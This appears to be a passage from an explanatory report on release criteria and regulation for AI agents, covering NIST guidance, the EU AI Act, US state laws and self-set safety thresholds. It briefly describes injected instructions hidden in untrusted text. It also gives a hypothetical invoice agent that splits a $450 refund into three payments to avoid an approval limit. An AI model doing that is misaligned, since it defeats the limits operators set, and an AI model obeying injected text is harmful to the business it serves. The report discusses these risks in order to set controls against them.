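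When a new panel of judges read the same extracts, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a comparison of 22 agents where the extracts had mostly changed, only 11 levels stayed the same. An outside assessment can be quite repeatable and still depend heavily on which files the assessor sees. All the judges came from one family of models, and no person rated the agents for comparison.

A correct rating can still overstate how safe an agent is. In the version used for the study, an agent could pass the safety gate by giving the model untrusted text in a separate, clearly marked place. Injected instructions normally arrive in that place, and the model may follow them despite the marking. The next version will rate such marking at most 1. To reach 2, the agent must either require approval for consequential actions after reading untrusted text or be limited to choices from a list fixed beforehand.

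Naik and colleagues rule out using a level to accept an agent for deployment, prove compliance or certify the agent. For now, the method works better as a plan for improvement, but its expiry rules are already useful for release. A level applies only to the version assessed, and test results that depend on a hosted model lapse when the provider changes the model.

### What NIST heard and what it has issued

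The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to approve or block an agent, but companies and regulators often build on its guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents.

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Respondents thought basic cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

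According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than create a new set of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and many others supported this. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer. In comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition proposed a minimum that comes close to a release criterion. They said organisations should do their own assessment of the threats each agent faces and its weaknesses, taking account of its autonomy, tools and environment. Their adversarial tests should include attacks that manipulate an agent's goals or exploit it over several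 steps.

These views come largely from companies that would have to follow the rules, so their preference for flexibility is unsurprising. They also have a practical point, since a company that already follows NIST's cybersecurity framework can add checks for agents more easily than it can adopt a second system.

NIST has since kept to voluntary guidance. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to produce guidelines that industry can turn into technical standards. In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten practices that are more directly relevant to release, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title reflects an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

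The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Under one of them, a developer should verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting the agent resume. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed known failures before restoring access to its long-running model.

A "control incident" requires a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, and that compromises the operator's limits. The invoice agent could cause one by splitting a $450 refund into three payments to avoid the approval limit. Paying a stranger because of hidden text in an invoice would not qualify, since an attacker gave the instruction, but a company needs a rule for restarting the agent after either event.

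*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October guidance also recommends independent testing, and calls the guidance the most detailed federal advice so far on securing sandboxes for model tests. On 9 November, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks and defences that now concentrates on agents. Comments are open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft gives testers a common vocabulary, so that companies mean the same thing when they report tests for the same attack, but it sets no pass marks.

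### The EU AI Act before and after release

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its release conditions on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, for access to education and for judging a person's creditworthiness. An agent that only checks invoices and issues refunds would not normally be high-risk, but if it writes to customers directly, it must make clear that they are dealing with AI. The agent would probably become high-risk if the company let it decide which private customers could be trusted with a payment plan.

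The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, must then complete a conformity assessment before release. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Naik and colleagues summarise Articles 12 to 15 as covering record-keeping, information for users, human oversight with a way to stop the system, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

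Article 9 of the Act comes closest to the release gates described so far. The provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. The Act requires thresholds but lets the provider choose their values.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Even one new sentence in a prompt could qualify if it weakened human oversight. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider assessed and documented in advance don't count. Developers therefore have a good reason to plan their updates, and the tests each must pass, before the first release. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes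 on the provider's duties.

After release, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. It must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner in the worst cases, such as within 10 days for a death. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

The Act's 2024 text applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company can find the date that applies to its system in the amended text.

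Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate and attack their own models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Many follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers following the code compare each risk with defined tiers, including a safety margin, before they continue with development or release. If a risk is unacceptable, they must take corrective action immediately.

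### American state laws and the White House accord

The American state laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so the invoice company would see their effects mainly in the documents its provider publishes. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both require safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires an audit, the first such requirement in a state law according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies in the White House accord have also accepted deadlines for auditors.

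| Rule | Main duties | Reports and audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
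| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies form internal safety teams | Companies hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it, but it doesn't prescribe the tests or the results. A company that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise such as OpenAI's to halt development at a certain capability level therefore has legal weight that it lacked as company policy alone.

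An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it tested every model as its framework promised. Readers of the published framework can judge only whether the promises are good. The value of the Illinois audits and those under the accord will depend on what the auditors may examine and publish, which was also the main dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessors.

The accord has no legal penalties, and the companies can leave it. Its advantage is that its deadline for hiring auditors comes more than a year before the Illinois audits begin.

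### Fixed thresholds and self-set thresholds

Most of the numbers in these laws determine which companies are covered or how soon they must report. New York's law, for example, has a $500 million threshold for company size and a 72-hour reporting deadline. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Exceeding that threshold brings extra duties but doesn't prevent release. None of the laws specifies how many attacks an agent must resist.

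A fixed threshold is attractive because everyone knows it in advance, competitors face the same one, and a company can't lower it the week before a launch. Thresholds that companies set for themselves have proved easy to change. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to hold back models, and OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

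Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. The EU's computing threshold covered a handful of models when the EU adopted it. artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, and suggests raising the threshold or considering what models can do. Computing power is also a poor measure of an agent's danger, which depends heavily on its permissions.

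A single pass mark for all agents would have a similar problem. The 95% safety score in Maiorano's gate may suit an internal chat assistant, but it is too lenient for an agent that makes payments.

Developers know their systems best, and if they set their own thresholds, they can respond to a new danger before a legislature has heard of it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical. A law with a list of approved tests might have taken years to include the right test.

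A company that sets its own release criteria can choose an easy target. California's penalties may encourage this, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to block 95% of attacks. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish numerical thresholds, with reasons, before testing. The EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to define their thresholds before testing, but not to publish them.

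An outside body can also specify how a company must test without specifying every result it must achieve. AgentStripes, for example, requires unseen attacks, at least five runs of each and, at its highest level only, testers independent of both the developer and the assessor. These requirements would suit many kinds of agent and would not need revising whenever models improve.

The argument for a fixed result is strongest where somebody other than the developer bears the loss. If the invoice agent refunds too much, the company pays, so it can reasonably decide how many such errors to tolerate. But when the agent wrongly refuses a customer a payment plan, most of the harm falls on the customer, and the company may hardly notice. A regulator therefore has much better reason to cap the error rate for payment plan refusals than for refunds.
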